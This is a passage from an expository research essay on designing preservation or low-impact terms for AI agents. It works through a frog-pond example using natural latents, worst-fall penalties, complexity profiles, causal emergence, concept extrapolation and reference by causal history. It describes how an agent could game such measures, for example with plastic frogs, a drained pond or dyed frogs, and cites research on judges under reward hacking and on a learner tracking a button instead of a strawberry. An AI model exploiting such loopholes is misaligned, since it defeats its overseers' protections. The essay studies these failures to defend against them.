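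### Why the translation must exist

If Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Alice's latent always equals both some function f₁ of the call and some function f₂ of the color. Given the value of Bob's latent, the call and the color are independent, so f₁ of the call and f₂ of the color are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of Bob's.

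With approximate conditions, the result becomes

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's.

To prove the converse, assume that Alice's latent satisfies mediation and is a function of Bob's latent, whichever permitted latent Bob uses. Bob could use the call itself, because once the call is known, hearing it again reveals nothing about the color. Alice's latent must then be a function of the call alone. Bob could also use the color, so Alice's latent must be a function of the color alone too. It therefore satisfies redundancy as well as mediation, which makes it natural. The mediation assumption is necessary because a constant is a function of everything, as a commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out.

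A preservation term needs only the first of these arguments. The old variable has to be recoverable from each part, and the new model has to explain how the parts are related.

### Gas and coins

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any two well-separated chunks, each containing very many molecules, have the same temperature, so either one is enough to measure it. Given the temperature, the exact motions in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in the other. This gives some reason to hope that De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent can still find temperature in its model after it adopts quantum mechanics. If the new model makes the same predictions about the two chunks as the old one, and its hidden variables explain why the chunks are alike, those variables must determine the temperature.

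In their numerical example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is 0. The majority side is approximately redundant, because it is nearly always the same in both batches. An observer who has seen the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly because of coins with a bias very close to one half.

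By the theorem, the uncertainty about the majority given the bias is at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit without any information. The bound can be halved because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts. An agent that replaced "mostly heads" with an exact bias would therefore keep almost all the information needed for a measure based on "mostly heads".

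### What a new model must keep about the frogs

The number of kinds of frog in the pond depends on each frog's kind, which is a natural latent between its call and its color. If a new model splits kind A into A1 and A2, it still determines which frogs are A. If it merges A and B into one species with two forms, it must still track the form to predict that frogs with the A call have the A color, so it still separates A from B.

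No combination of the feeding groups from earlier contains exactly the frogs of kind C, but the groups are not a counterexample because they come nowhere near satisfying mediation. Suppose the three kinds are equally common and a frog's call and color each identify its kind with certainty. Call and color then share log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Half of the frogs in the open-water group are A, a quarter are B and a quarter are C, so the entropy of kind within that group is 1.5 bits, and it is the same in the other groups. Knowing where a frog feeds therefore explains less than 0.1 bits of the 1.58. An agent that adopts the feeding groups must either keep another variable that determines the kinds or become worse at predicting which colors go with which calls.

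The best argument for basing a preservation term on natural latents is that a better model can rename or subdivide the kinds, but can't drop them without losing accuracy.

However, the theorem doesn't help anyone find the kinds in the new model. Bob's latent might determine the kind completely but encode it in a scrambled form that is useless without the key. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have the hard task of matching words to latents.

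### Three variables and their parts

Designers might want to base a measure on the temperature of the pond, the body plan of a kind of frog or the markings of one frog. Each is natural between some parts of the world and not between others:

| Variable | Natural between | Not natural between |
|---|---|---|
| Water temperature | Water samples from two ends of the pond | The same spot in January and July |
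| Body plan of kind A | Two groups of A frogs | A group of A frogs and a group of B frogs |
| One frog's markings | The same frog in May and June | Two different frogs |

The temperature of a well-mixed pond is the easiest case, because it can be determined from either of two jars of the water. A measure that penalized warming should still work if the agent switched to a model stated in molecules, but it would not stop the agent from harming the pond's frogs while keeping the water cool.

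*Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs, and the body plan of kind A plays the same role for its frogs. A single frog reveals the body plan only roughly, since a frog that has lost a leg would give the wrong number of legs. Wentworth and Lorell get a tighter bound for 1,000 rolls of a die by comparing the first 500 with the last 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate part, and comparing groups of frogs helps in the same way. But a measure that checked only whether the body plan was still recoverable would protect very little, because an agent could satisfy it by draining the pond and keeping two jars of preserved frogs.

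A frog's spots can't be inferred from other frogs, but photographs of that frog taken in May and in June both show them. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, in which part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over a period while the rest becomes scrambled. The unchanged part is then an approximate natural latent between the system's states at the start and end of the period. The frog's spots may qualify for as long as it lives, but its position changes too much.

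The theorem requires some initial description of the world. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations into parts. This is a weaker assumption than a shared list of species, because the parts can be places, times or sensors, which a new theory of biology need not change. The assumption is more of a problem for the spots, because comparing "this frog in May" with "this frog in June" requires knowing which frog is which, and a biologist might well tell them apart by their spots.

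Different choices of parts also give many natural latents. Adragna noted in a comment on the idea that any group of dogs shares the general properties of dogs plus whatever else its members happen to have in common, such as three legs and grey fur. The pond's 12 frogs form 4,083 groups of two or more, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a learner to represent one of these groups rather than another.

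Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with part of this problem. According to *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, it allows a separate latent for every group of observations and scores a model by how little information it uses to describe each group. A model of the pond could have one latent for what all frogs share and another for what only A frogs share. In a model with a perfect score, each latent must be recoverable from any single observation it affects. Many groups get a constant latent because their members share nothing beyond what larger groups already share. Two models with perfect scores agree on the latents for each group taken together with those for the larger groups that contain it, provided both models start from the same list of observations.

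### The effect of noise

Exact natural latents hardly ever exist. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* connects the conditions for one to two quantities that information theorists defined in the 1970s. The first is the most information that an observer of X₁ and an observer of X₂ can both work out with certainty without communicating. The second is the least information that a variable must contain to explain the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂. An exact natural latent exists only if the two quantities are equal.

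They are both 1 bit if X₂ is a perfect copy of a coin flip X₁. If a fresh flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, X₁ and X₂ still share 0.955 bits, but no information can be worked out with certainty both from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the two share 0.531 bits, and a complete explanation needs 0.873 bits.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives a rule that connects the errors for any latent and any two parts:

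I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = [I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂)] + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The left side measures what each part still reveals about Λ once the other is known. The bracket is the information Λ carries beyond what the parts share, and the last term is the mediation error. For the copy with 10% errors, the left side is at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits for any latent with zero mediation error.

More data doesn't always remove this remainder. If Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her sample and so halves the variance of the estimated bias. This adds half a bit of information about the bias, however many times they each roll. That limits how precisely two observers can share a concept, but it need not be a problem if a designer can use a coarser variable. The majority side of the coin, for example, had an error of only 0.058 bits.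 Similarly, "warmer than 20 degrees" can be recovered more reliably from two jars than the exact temperature can, unless the pond is very close to 20 degrees.

Another difficulty is that a latent may contain random noise of its own. Such a latent can satisfy a weaker version of redundancy, in which the other part reveals nothing more about Λ once one part is known. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that any noisy ("stochastic") natural latent can be replaced by a noise-free one that is nearly as good. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw in the proof.

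In August 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a new proof, which the proof-checking program Lean verified. Lorell's *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* shows that the noise-free latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the noisy one. Contributors soon reduced the factor to 96. One also extended the result to any number of parts and showed that the factor for two parts can't go below about 1.95.

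Even a factor of 96 is too large for most practical purposes. A constant can always serve as a noise-free latent, and its total error is the information that the parts share, which is 1.58 bits for the calls and colors. The bound therefore improves on a constant only if the noisy latent's total error is below about 0.016 bits. A factor near 2 would be much more useful.

### When the new model predicts better

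Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but an agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better than the old one. The theorem still applies in some of these cases, because the agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. If a molecular model improves the agent's forecasts of water chemistry but leaves its predictions about calls and colors unchanged, the kinds of frog still carry over to the new model.

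Small disagreements about X₁ and X₂ themselves can lead to very different natural latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell gave a counterexample to their own approach. A channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits out of millions. Yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

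A commenter doubted that this was a fault, since one clever experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep both hypotheses, each with its own latents, and assign probabilities to them. Both replies seem reasonable. Odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 are about a quadrillion to one, so Alice and Bob disagree very strongly, and the divergence is small only relative to the size of the channel. Wentworth and Lorell found a way to construct latents that are less sensitive to such differences, but their general guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows.

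For a preservation term, natural latents are most reliable where the old model was already about as good as the new one. People have long been able to tell common frogs apart, so a new model may add little. Natural latents are less reliable for moths that only a genetic test can separate, because discovering that they are different species changes the agent's predictions about exactly the features that define a species.

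### When the agent changes the pond

Whether a latent is natural depends on the probability distribution, and an agent that acts on a pond changes that distribution. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates this with a field of red tulips and yellow sunflowers, where species is a natural latent between a plant's color and its height. If someone painted every tulip blue, anyone using the old model would have to revise it.

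If an agent dyes all 12 frogs the same shade of green, color no longer reveals anything about kind, and the only natural latent between call and color is a constant. A program that searched for natural latents from scratch would then find one kind instead of three, although no frog had died. The agent could also drain the pond and set out plastic frogs in three colors, with a different recorded call for each color. The same program would find three kinds, and the preservation term would be zero.

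The designer could avoid the fresh search by keeping the latent that was natural in the original pond, but the theorem no longer applies to that latent once the agent has altered the pond. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers a partial remedy. If a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of several distributions, and stays so when the proportions of the mixture change, it is approximately natural over each of them. A designer could mix data from undisturbed ponds, ponds with dyed frogs and ponds with plastic ones, and look for a latent that is approximately natural in all of them. It would probably have to depend on more than color and sound, such as whether the frogs eat. As with labeled decoys, somebody has to think of the cases to include.

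### Natural variables that nobody values

The two conditions do not refer to what anyone wants. The sound of a loudspeaker is natural between two microphones, and so is the noise of the digger that drains the pond. A designer may be able to use the theorem to identify which variables are likely to survive a change of model, but choosing among them is a separate task.

People also value things that fail the conditions. One commenter on *Natural Latents* observed that humans often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. For example, whether a frog is in pain may not be recoverable from its call or color. Similarly, most of the text of a unique manuscript can't be recovered from any other book, so the text is a natural latent only between the manuscript at one time and the same manuscript at another. A designer who looked for natural latents between books would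 find only what the books have in common.

A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* asked how the theory handles synergistic information, which no part contains by itself, and gave the example of a dog described at the level of atoms. The simplest case is whether two coin flips match. Neither flip alone gives any information about the answer, so the answer is not redundant at all across the flips. Much of the structure in an organism or an ecosystem may be like this, because it depends on how the parts fit together. This seems a serious limitation for a theory of structure, although a dog's anatomy may still be recoverable from observations of the same dog at two times.

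### Evidence so far

Researchers have tested the theory much less than they have developed it. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which contained the flawed proof, suggested finding noisy natural latents in a dataset by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The flaw doesn't affect this suggestion. But in June 2026, *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* said that a mature program, in which theorems lead to predictions and predictions lead to experiments, mostly hadn't happened yet.

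De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, built a system that compresses images for several computer vision tasks, with one channel for the information the tasks share and separate channels for the rest. This suggests that networks can learn to separate shared information when engineers design them to, but it is not evidence that an ordinary world model does so on its own. The agreement between trained networks on broad categories fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, though similar training data could also explain it.

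In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one author warned that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models was probably deeply confused about it. They planned to finish the underlying theory of agency first. Until someone can find natural latents in a trained network, a designer can use the conditions mainly to check a proposed variable, by testing whether separate samples, frogs or dates all give the same value for it.

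## Measuring at several levels and acting on disagreement

A designer who doesn't know which variables will survive a change of model can measure the pond in several ways and let the worst result set the penalty. Each description dᵢ on a list has its own measure mᵢ, and the penalty is λ times

max over i of [mᵢ(dᵢ(s₀)) − mᵢ(dᵢ(s))]

or zero if no score has fallen. The agent then can't make up for a loss under one description with a gain under another.

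### The worst fall

The measures need a common scale, because a fall of four frogs can't be compared directly with a fall of four kilograms of reeds. A simple way to provide one is to divide each fall by the measure's baseline value. In the earlier case where a new model split kinds A and B while kind C died out, the number of kinds rose by a third, from 3 to 4, and the number of frogs fell by a third, from 12 to 8. The worst fall is therefore 1/3. With λ = 15 the penalty is 5, the same as the original measure gave for the loss of kind C. Draining the pond incurs the full penalty of 15, which exceeds the 10 the agent gets for the job. If the designer had averaged the two changes instead, they would have canceled out.

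An attack now has to keep every score on the list high at once. Blending the frogs preserves the molecules but not the frog count. Plastic frogs might preserve a count based on photographs, but they eat no insects, so a measure of insects eaten would fall. Adding a description to the list never lowers the penalty for a given state. If the agent could choose which description to use, an extra one could lower the penalty but never raise it.

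Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a much larger version of this idea. They would describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and penalize an AI system if switching it on changed the probabilities of their values. They expected evasion to become rapidly harder as the list grew, because the system would have to satisfy all the constraints together. The variables don't need to keep their meaning. For example, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in a world with no stock exchange. This makes the proposal less vulnerable than most to a change of ontology, although an agent could still fake the signal on any one wire.

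Their formula takes the maximum over complete combinations of values, not over single variables:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | on) − P(V_w | off)|

V_w is the full list of values in world w, and "on" and "off" refer to the AI system. R can be tiny even when the system makes a large change. Imagine 100 yes-or-no variables, of which 99 behave like fair coins whether or not the system is on, while the system reliably switches the last one from "no" to "yes". Each full list of values has a probability of at most 1 in 2⁹⁹, so R is no larger than that. Comparing the variables one at a time would give a maximum difference of 1. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that softer versions of their formula might work, but for a preservation term it seems better to take the largest difference across separate descriptions.

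Researchers who train language models use a similar rule. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a method that scores each response by the lowest reward that any model in a group implies.

### Paralysis and the choice of scales

Useful work often lowers some measure. If an agent clears 60% of the baseline weight of algae from a choked pond, the frogs and fish may benefit, but with λ = 15 the penalty is 15 × 0.6 = 9, almost twice the penalty for killing a third of the frogs.

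Natural variation adds to the problem if the baseline is the starting state. If each of 20 measures has a 10% chance of dropping noticeably in a given month for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the drops are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one drops. With 100 measures it is nearly certain. Comparing the pond with a prediction of what would have happened without the agent removes much of this variation, but not the effects of the agent's own work.

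Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty so heavy that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system acts. They doubt that this is safe, because after a million harmless reductions, the next might skip the range of penalties at which the system acts safely and lead straight to dangerous behavior. There may also be no such range, since even the news that the system had done something could affect economic policy or the development of AI. They suggest exempting a chosen output from the penalty, which lets the system be useful but removes the penalty's protection against that output's effects.

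A penalty based only on the largest fall also ignores smaller losses. If one of the pond's two herons flies away, the largest fall is 1/2, and the agent can then kill six of the 12 frogs without adding to its penalty. Summing the falls would fix this, but the sum would count one dead frog several times if the list of measures included the number of frogs, their weight and the loudness of their calls.

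Changing the scales can reverse which loss counts as worse. Measured as a share of the baseline, losing one of two herons (0.5) is worse than losing four of 12 frogs (0.33). A designer might instead divide each loss by how much that count usually varies from year to year. If the heron count typically varies by one and the frog count by two, the heron loss scores 1 and the frog loss scores 2, so losing the frogs counts as worse.

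The designer still has to choose which descriptions to include, because listing every possible one would heavily penalize every action. For any two different states, some map gives the first a high score and the second a low one. The list has to be short enough to let the agent work and varied enough to catch attacks, and the formula doesn't specify which descriptions belong on it.

### The complexity profile

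The complexity profile, developed by Yaneer Bar-Yam and other physicists who study complex systems, gives an amount of information for each scale of a system. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) defines the scale of a piece of information as the number of components that share it. The profile's value at scale k, written C(k), is the total information at scale k or higher.

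Four frogs can serve as the components. In any minute, each frog is equally likely to call or stay silent, so each is one fair bit. If the frogs call independently, they share no information, and describing all four takes 4 bits. If they always call together, all four share a single bit, which is enough to describe them. They could also form two pairs whose members always match.

| Scale k | Independent | All together | Two pairs |
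|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Allen and colleagues prove that the total always equals the sum of the components' separate information, however the components depend on one another, so the total can't be used to detect lost coordination. If noise from a digger broke up the chorus but each frog still called in half of all minutes, the total would stay at 4, while ordinary entropy, C(1), would rise from 1 to 4. The profile would show the loss by falling 1 bit at each of scales 2, 3 and 4.

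But the total is fixed as long as each frog's own behavior stays the same, so a rise at one scale requires a fall at another. An agent that penalizes the worst fall over all scales would therefore penalize any change in the profile. It would penalize forming a chorus more than breaking one up, because forming one lowers C(1) by 3 bits, while breaking one up lowers no scale by more than 1 bit. So the designer still has to choose which scales to protect.

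The profile can also be negative. Suppose two frogs call independently, and a third calls exactly when one of them, but not both, is calling. Any two of the frogs look unrelated, but together they determine whether the third calls. The profile's values at scales 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 2 and −1. Without the third frog they would be 2, 0 and 0, so adding it lowers the profile at scale 3.

*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) replaces this profile with one that avoids negative values. The method divides the system into two parts, then divides one of those parts, and so on until each component stands alone. Each cut contributes the information that the two new pieces share. The new profile also needs far fewer calculations than the original, which requires a value for every combination of components.

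The result now depends on the order of the cuts. When frogs 1 and 2 match and frogs 3 and 4 match, the profile is 2, 2, 0, 0 if the first cut splits both pairs, and 2, 0, 1, 1 if it keeps each pair together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call the ways of cutting "different nested ontologies". They argue that none is correct in an absolute sense, though some are far better than others for almost any purpose, and they suggest cutting between components that share a lot of information. Their aim was to compare systems with their environments, and their main theorem holds under any scheme of cuts if both are cut in the same way. Likewise, an agent should apply the same scheme to the baseline and the present state.

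Both versions start from a list of basic components. If a world model treats each matching pair as one object, the chorus of four becomes a chorus of two, and its total falls from 4 to 2. Allen and colleagues let a component have a larger scale, so counting each pair as two units would restore the total. But someone has to know that a pair should count as two, and they concede that nobody can list the components of a real biological or social system exactly. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) offers an approximation that counts the groups of linked components with at least k members. This works best when it is clear which components are linked, as it might be for a chorus of frogs but probably not for a whole wetland.

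### Finding the level from the system's behavior

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed causal emergence, a theory that could be used to choose a level of description without relying on anyone's judgment of what matters. The chosen level is the one at which causes and effects are clearest. Their measure, effective information, is the number of bits the starting state would reveal about the next one if the system were set to each of its states equally often. They then search possible groupings of states for the one with the highest value.

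A model of a pond might have eight states: seven arrangements of living frogs, and an empty pond. Each living arrangement leads to any of the seven with equal probability, and an empty pond stays empty. The effective information is about 0.54 bits, because knowing today's exact arrangement does little to predict tomorrow's. If we group the seven arrangements as "frogs present", each of the two remaining states reliably leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) analyzes systems of this type. The theory would pick out the presence of frogs as the right level, which is encouraging if the goal is to protect them.

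But the gain depends on weighting all states equally, which gives the empty pond a weight of 1/8 when there are eight states and 1/2 when there are two. If the coarse description keeps the original weights, 7/8 for "frogs present" and 1/8 for "empty", its effective information is also 0.54 bits and the gain disappears. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a similar criticism. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) replies that other measures of causation still show gains when the weights come from observed behavior.

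*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revised the theory to answer this criticism and another, that the original picked a single level and ignored the rest. The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to one next state, and specificity is high when different states have different effects. Grouping the eight-state pond's states raises its score from 0.18 to 1. The revised theory doesn't need equal weights to detect a gain, but Hoel still recommends them because otherwise the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains.

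The revision also finds gains that the original missed. If the pond had four living arrangements that shuffled among themselves and four dry ones that did the same, effective information would be 1 bit with or without grouping, but grouping would raise the new score from 1/3 to 1. Hoel then follows a path of successively coarser groupings and credits each step with its share of the total gain. A designer could put every level that contributes to the gain on the list for the worst-fall rule.

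Someone must still choose the path, and the search quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and 20 states in about 52 trillion. Hoel discusses shortcuts for larger systems. *Emergence* (2025) notes that the original theory required a strategy for grouping states in advance. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work that also requires the grouped states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. This would guard against keeping too little detail. For example, knowing only "frogs present" gives a one-in-seven chance of guessing the arrangement, and the arrangements might differ in which kinds are alive.

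A better world model can undermine the method. Suppose the agent learns enough about molecules to predict exactly which arrangement follows which, and no two arrangements lead to the same one. The detailed description then already scores 1, so grouping adds nothing and "frogs present" drops off the list, although the frogs have not changed. Hoel accepts that the gains vanish under these conditions, but considers such conditions far from those in most causal models in science. This is a good defense of the theory as an account of science, but it is less reassuring for a preservation term, because an agent that keeps improving its predictions moves toward the point where the measure no longer counts the frogs.

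### Stopping when concepts come apart

When descriptions disagree, an agent could stop and ask someone instead of treating every disagreement as a loss. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong uses the term model splintering for a change that makes once-valid concepts invalid or ill-defined. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending such concepts safely to the new situation.

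Suppose every frog of kind A in the training data was green and had a high call. "Protect the green frogs" and "protect the high-calling frogs" fit that data equally well. The agent then finds green frogs with low calls and brown frogs with high ones, so the two goals conflict. Armstrong proposes that the agent become cautious, or ask for guidance, when reasonable extensions of its goal disagree. It can carry on if it only discovers that all the old A frogs also have webbed feet, as do all the new frogs that are green and high-calling.

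The word "reasonable" is essential because "Protect the green frogs, except any born after today" also fits all the old data, and if the agent had to consider such rules, it would have to ask about everything. Armstrong and Levinstein had already found no easy way to separate natural categories from artificial ones like this.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested concept extrapolation in a video game where an agent must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test the coin could be anywhere. The team's algorithm used images from 50 new levels, without reward information, to produce two candidate goals matching these descriptions. One agent maximized the average of both. For another, a person chose the right goal after looking at a picture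 illustrating each.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Trained in the ordinary way | 59.13% |
| Maximizes the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| Uses the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent sometimes left the coin behind and jumped against the right-hand wall. A single answer from a person made a clear difference, which supports asking someone when goals conflict. But the algorithm is proprietary, the test covered one game, and it is easy to show someone two candidate goals. The coin's position changed while the format of the agent's images stayed the same, so the experiment tested a new situation rather than a new ontology.

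*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), a related method, trains several classifiers that agree on the labeled examples but differ on unlabeled ones, then selects among them. Its tests include data in which an irrelevant feature predicts the label perfectly, so the labeled examples alone can't show which feature matters.

For the pond, the agent could ask a person whenever its measures move too far apart. It would ask if the number of kinds rose by a third while the number of frogs fell by a third. Clearing the algae would also trigger a question, but a person could then approve the work, which the worst-fall rule might have prevented. However, an agent with a long list of measures could ask so often that people approved its requests without reading them.

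### When the descriptions fail together

Disagreement between measures can't reveal an error they all share. If ten measures all depend on one camera, replacing the frogs with convincing plastic ones could keep all ten scores high. Different cameras wouldn't help if the agent's world model wrongly predicted that the frogs would survive, since every measure of a planned future would rely on that prediction. And if none of the measures covered the blind fish in a sealed lake, the measures would still agree as the fish died.

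Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyzed the same problem for groups of AI judges that score a language model's answers. If J judges have equally large errors and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, ten judges count as about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand count as slightly less than two. In one set of tests, panels of four judges counted as about 1.5 independent judges.

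They also proved that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. In the pond example, the same ten scores could come from an intact pond that every measure rates correctly or from a ruined one that every measure overrates by the same amount. As with a frozen judge, searching through more plans makes such errors more dangerous. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the bound on how much the winning plan's score overstates its quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. Going from 1,000 plans to 10 million therefore raises the bound by about half.

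Taking the lowest score didn't clearly help in their experiment, in which five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The lowest-score rule selected a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems, the average for 10.0%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. Neither difference from the average was statistically clear. Using all five judges reduced inflated scores compared with using one. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence about which rule to use.

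Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. They recommend two checks whose errors are unrelated, preferably because the checks work in different ways. At the pond, sending a person with a net and having a laboratory test fresh water samples for frog DNA would be more useful than taking another ten measures from the same camera.

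## Identifying protected things by their history

Every measure so far identifies the frogs by their traits, such as their appearance, their diet or how their parts interact. A designer could instead point and say "these frogs, and whatever descends from them" or "this reef, and whatever grows from it". The agent would still need descriptions to find the frogs, but it would treat those descriptions as evidence about which animals the designer pointed at. It could then correct a description without changing what it protects.

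### Water before chemistry

The proposal borrows from the theory that a word refers to a thing because of a causal connection between the two. The older description theory holds that a word applies to whatever fits a description speakers associate with it, such as "a large, striped, four-legged cat" for "tiger". Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, explains the arguments that Saul Kripke and other philosophers made against the description theory around 1970. A tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. If Aristotle had died young, "the last great philosopher of antiquity" would have described Plato, but "Aristotle" would still have referred to Aristotle. People can also refer to things they are wrong about. Almost everyone who mentions the mathematician Peano thinks he discovered Peano's axioms, which Dedekind discovered, yet they are still talking about Peano.

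In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and an English speaker from Earth might have called both of them "water". Putnam argues that this would have been a mistake even then, because "water" already meant the liquid in Earth's lakes and anything else that is the same liquid. Chemists later found out what makes two samples the same liquid, but this didn't change what the word referred to.

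Suppose someone points at a glass and says "this is water". Putnam distinguishes two ways to extend the definition to other possible worlds:

1. In any world W, water is whatever is the same liquid as the contents of the glass in W.
2. In any world W, water is whatever is the same liquid as the contents of the glass in the actual world.

A planning agent told to protect "the animals in this pond" could read the phrase in two ways. If it means whichever animals are in the pond in each possible future the agent is choosing between, the agent can replace the frogs with ducks and protect the ducks. If it means the animals that were there when the designer pointed to the pond, the agent has to protect the frogs.

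Putnam also admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still refers to elms because he can rely on other people who can tell the difference. Likewise, a designer can protect both kinds of frog in kind A without knowing that there are two. But the designer then relies on an expert who can tell them apart, and that expert may be the agent, which has a stake in the answer.

This theory of reference is now widely accepted. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sawyer says in New Statesman (2025). But the theory is about human language, and it leaves open how to build a machine whose goal refers to things in this way.

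### The finger and the strawberry

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* discusses that problem using the example of an AI system that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal. During training, one person places objects in front of the system's camera, and another presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry on the pedestal. The button corresponds to the finger in the title. The strawberry affects the button through the second person's eyes and judgment, and the system has to work out which link in this causal chain the designers care about.

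The evidence favors the wrong link. Suppose the person labels 1,000 scenes and gets three wrong, once because she slipped on a banana peel and hit the button while a scarf was on the pedestal. "There is a strawberry" matches 997 of the labels. "Something causes the button to be pressed" matches all 1,000, because it covers her mistakes as well as her correct labels. A system that understands people well enough to use the second rule will find that it predicts the labels better. Experiments strengthen this evidence, since a plastic strawberry that fools the person also gets a positive label.

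Demski's bridge classifier had the same trouble with "whatever people labeled as a bridge". Yudkowsky suggests some possible remedies. A conservative agent would reach its goal in ways that closely resemble the training examples, which amounts to preferring things with a familiar history. If every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, the agent would shop there too. The agent could also ask the designers which concept they meant, provided that it uses words or descriptions instead of testing actual fakes on them. Or the learning algorithm could look for a simple relation between the object and the label that doesn't pass through a model of the person. Yudkowsky warns that the algorithm might still learn a model of the person, represented as some very complicated property of strawberries.

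Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes testing any solution by whether the algorithm still pursues the real cause when it can fake its own sensor data or make fake objects. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* poses a small version of the problem, in which scientists want to distinguish patterns caused by gliders from identical patterns with another cause. Nobody has yet solved the problem for a capable agent.

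### What history rules out

If an agent could follow such a pointer, many re-description attacks would fail. Plastic frogs wouldn't count as the protected frogs, because they come from a factory. A pond restocked with 12 new frogs of the same three kinds might match the original on every present measurement, but the new frogs don't descend from the ones the designer pointed at. The agent that made the swap would know this, because the swap is part of its plan. A judge who saw only the finished pond wouldn't know, so a history-based score needs records of what happened as well as observations of the result.

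The designer has to specify which causal processes count as "the right history", including growth and reproduction but excluding copying. Otherwise a scan of a forest would qualify, because it exists because of the forest and every detail in it traces back to a particular tree. The agent's world model has to represent these processes.

Pointing at a particular wetland also sets its boundaries. The agent that drained the driest part of a wetland raised its score only because the drained land no longer counted. If the measure covers all 100 hectares that the designer pointed at, the score falls, because the remaining 1,800 frogs average 18 per hectare, down from 30.

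### The dire wolf dispute

In April 2025, a dispute over three wolf pups was about whether a thing's traits or its history make it what it is. The company Colossal Biosciences announced on April 7 that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. *Reviving the Dire Wolf?* (Azevedo and Magalhães-Sant'Ana, 2025) describes the method. Researchers sequenced DNA from two fossils and compared it with gray wolf DNA. They used the ancient DNA as a template for 20 edits to 14 genes in gray wolf cells, without inserting any of it. They then moved the nuclei of these cells into dog eggs, and dogs carried the pups.

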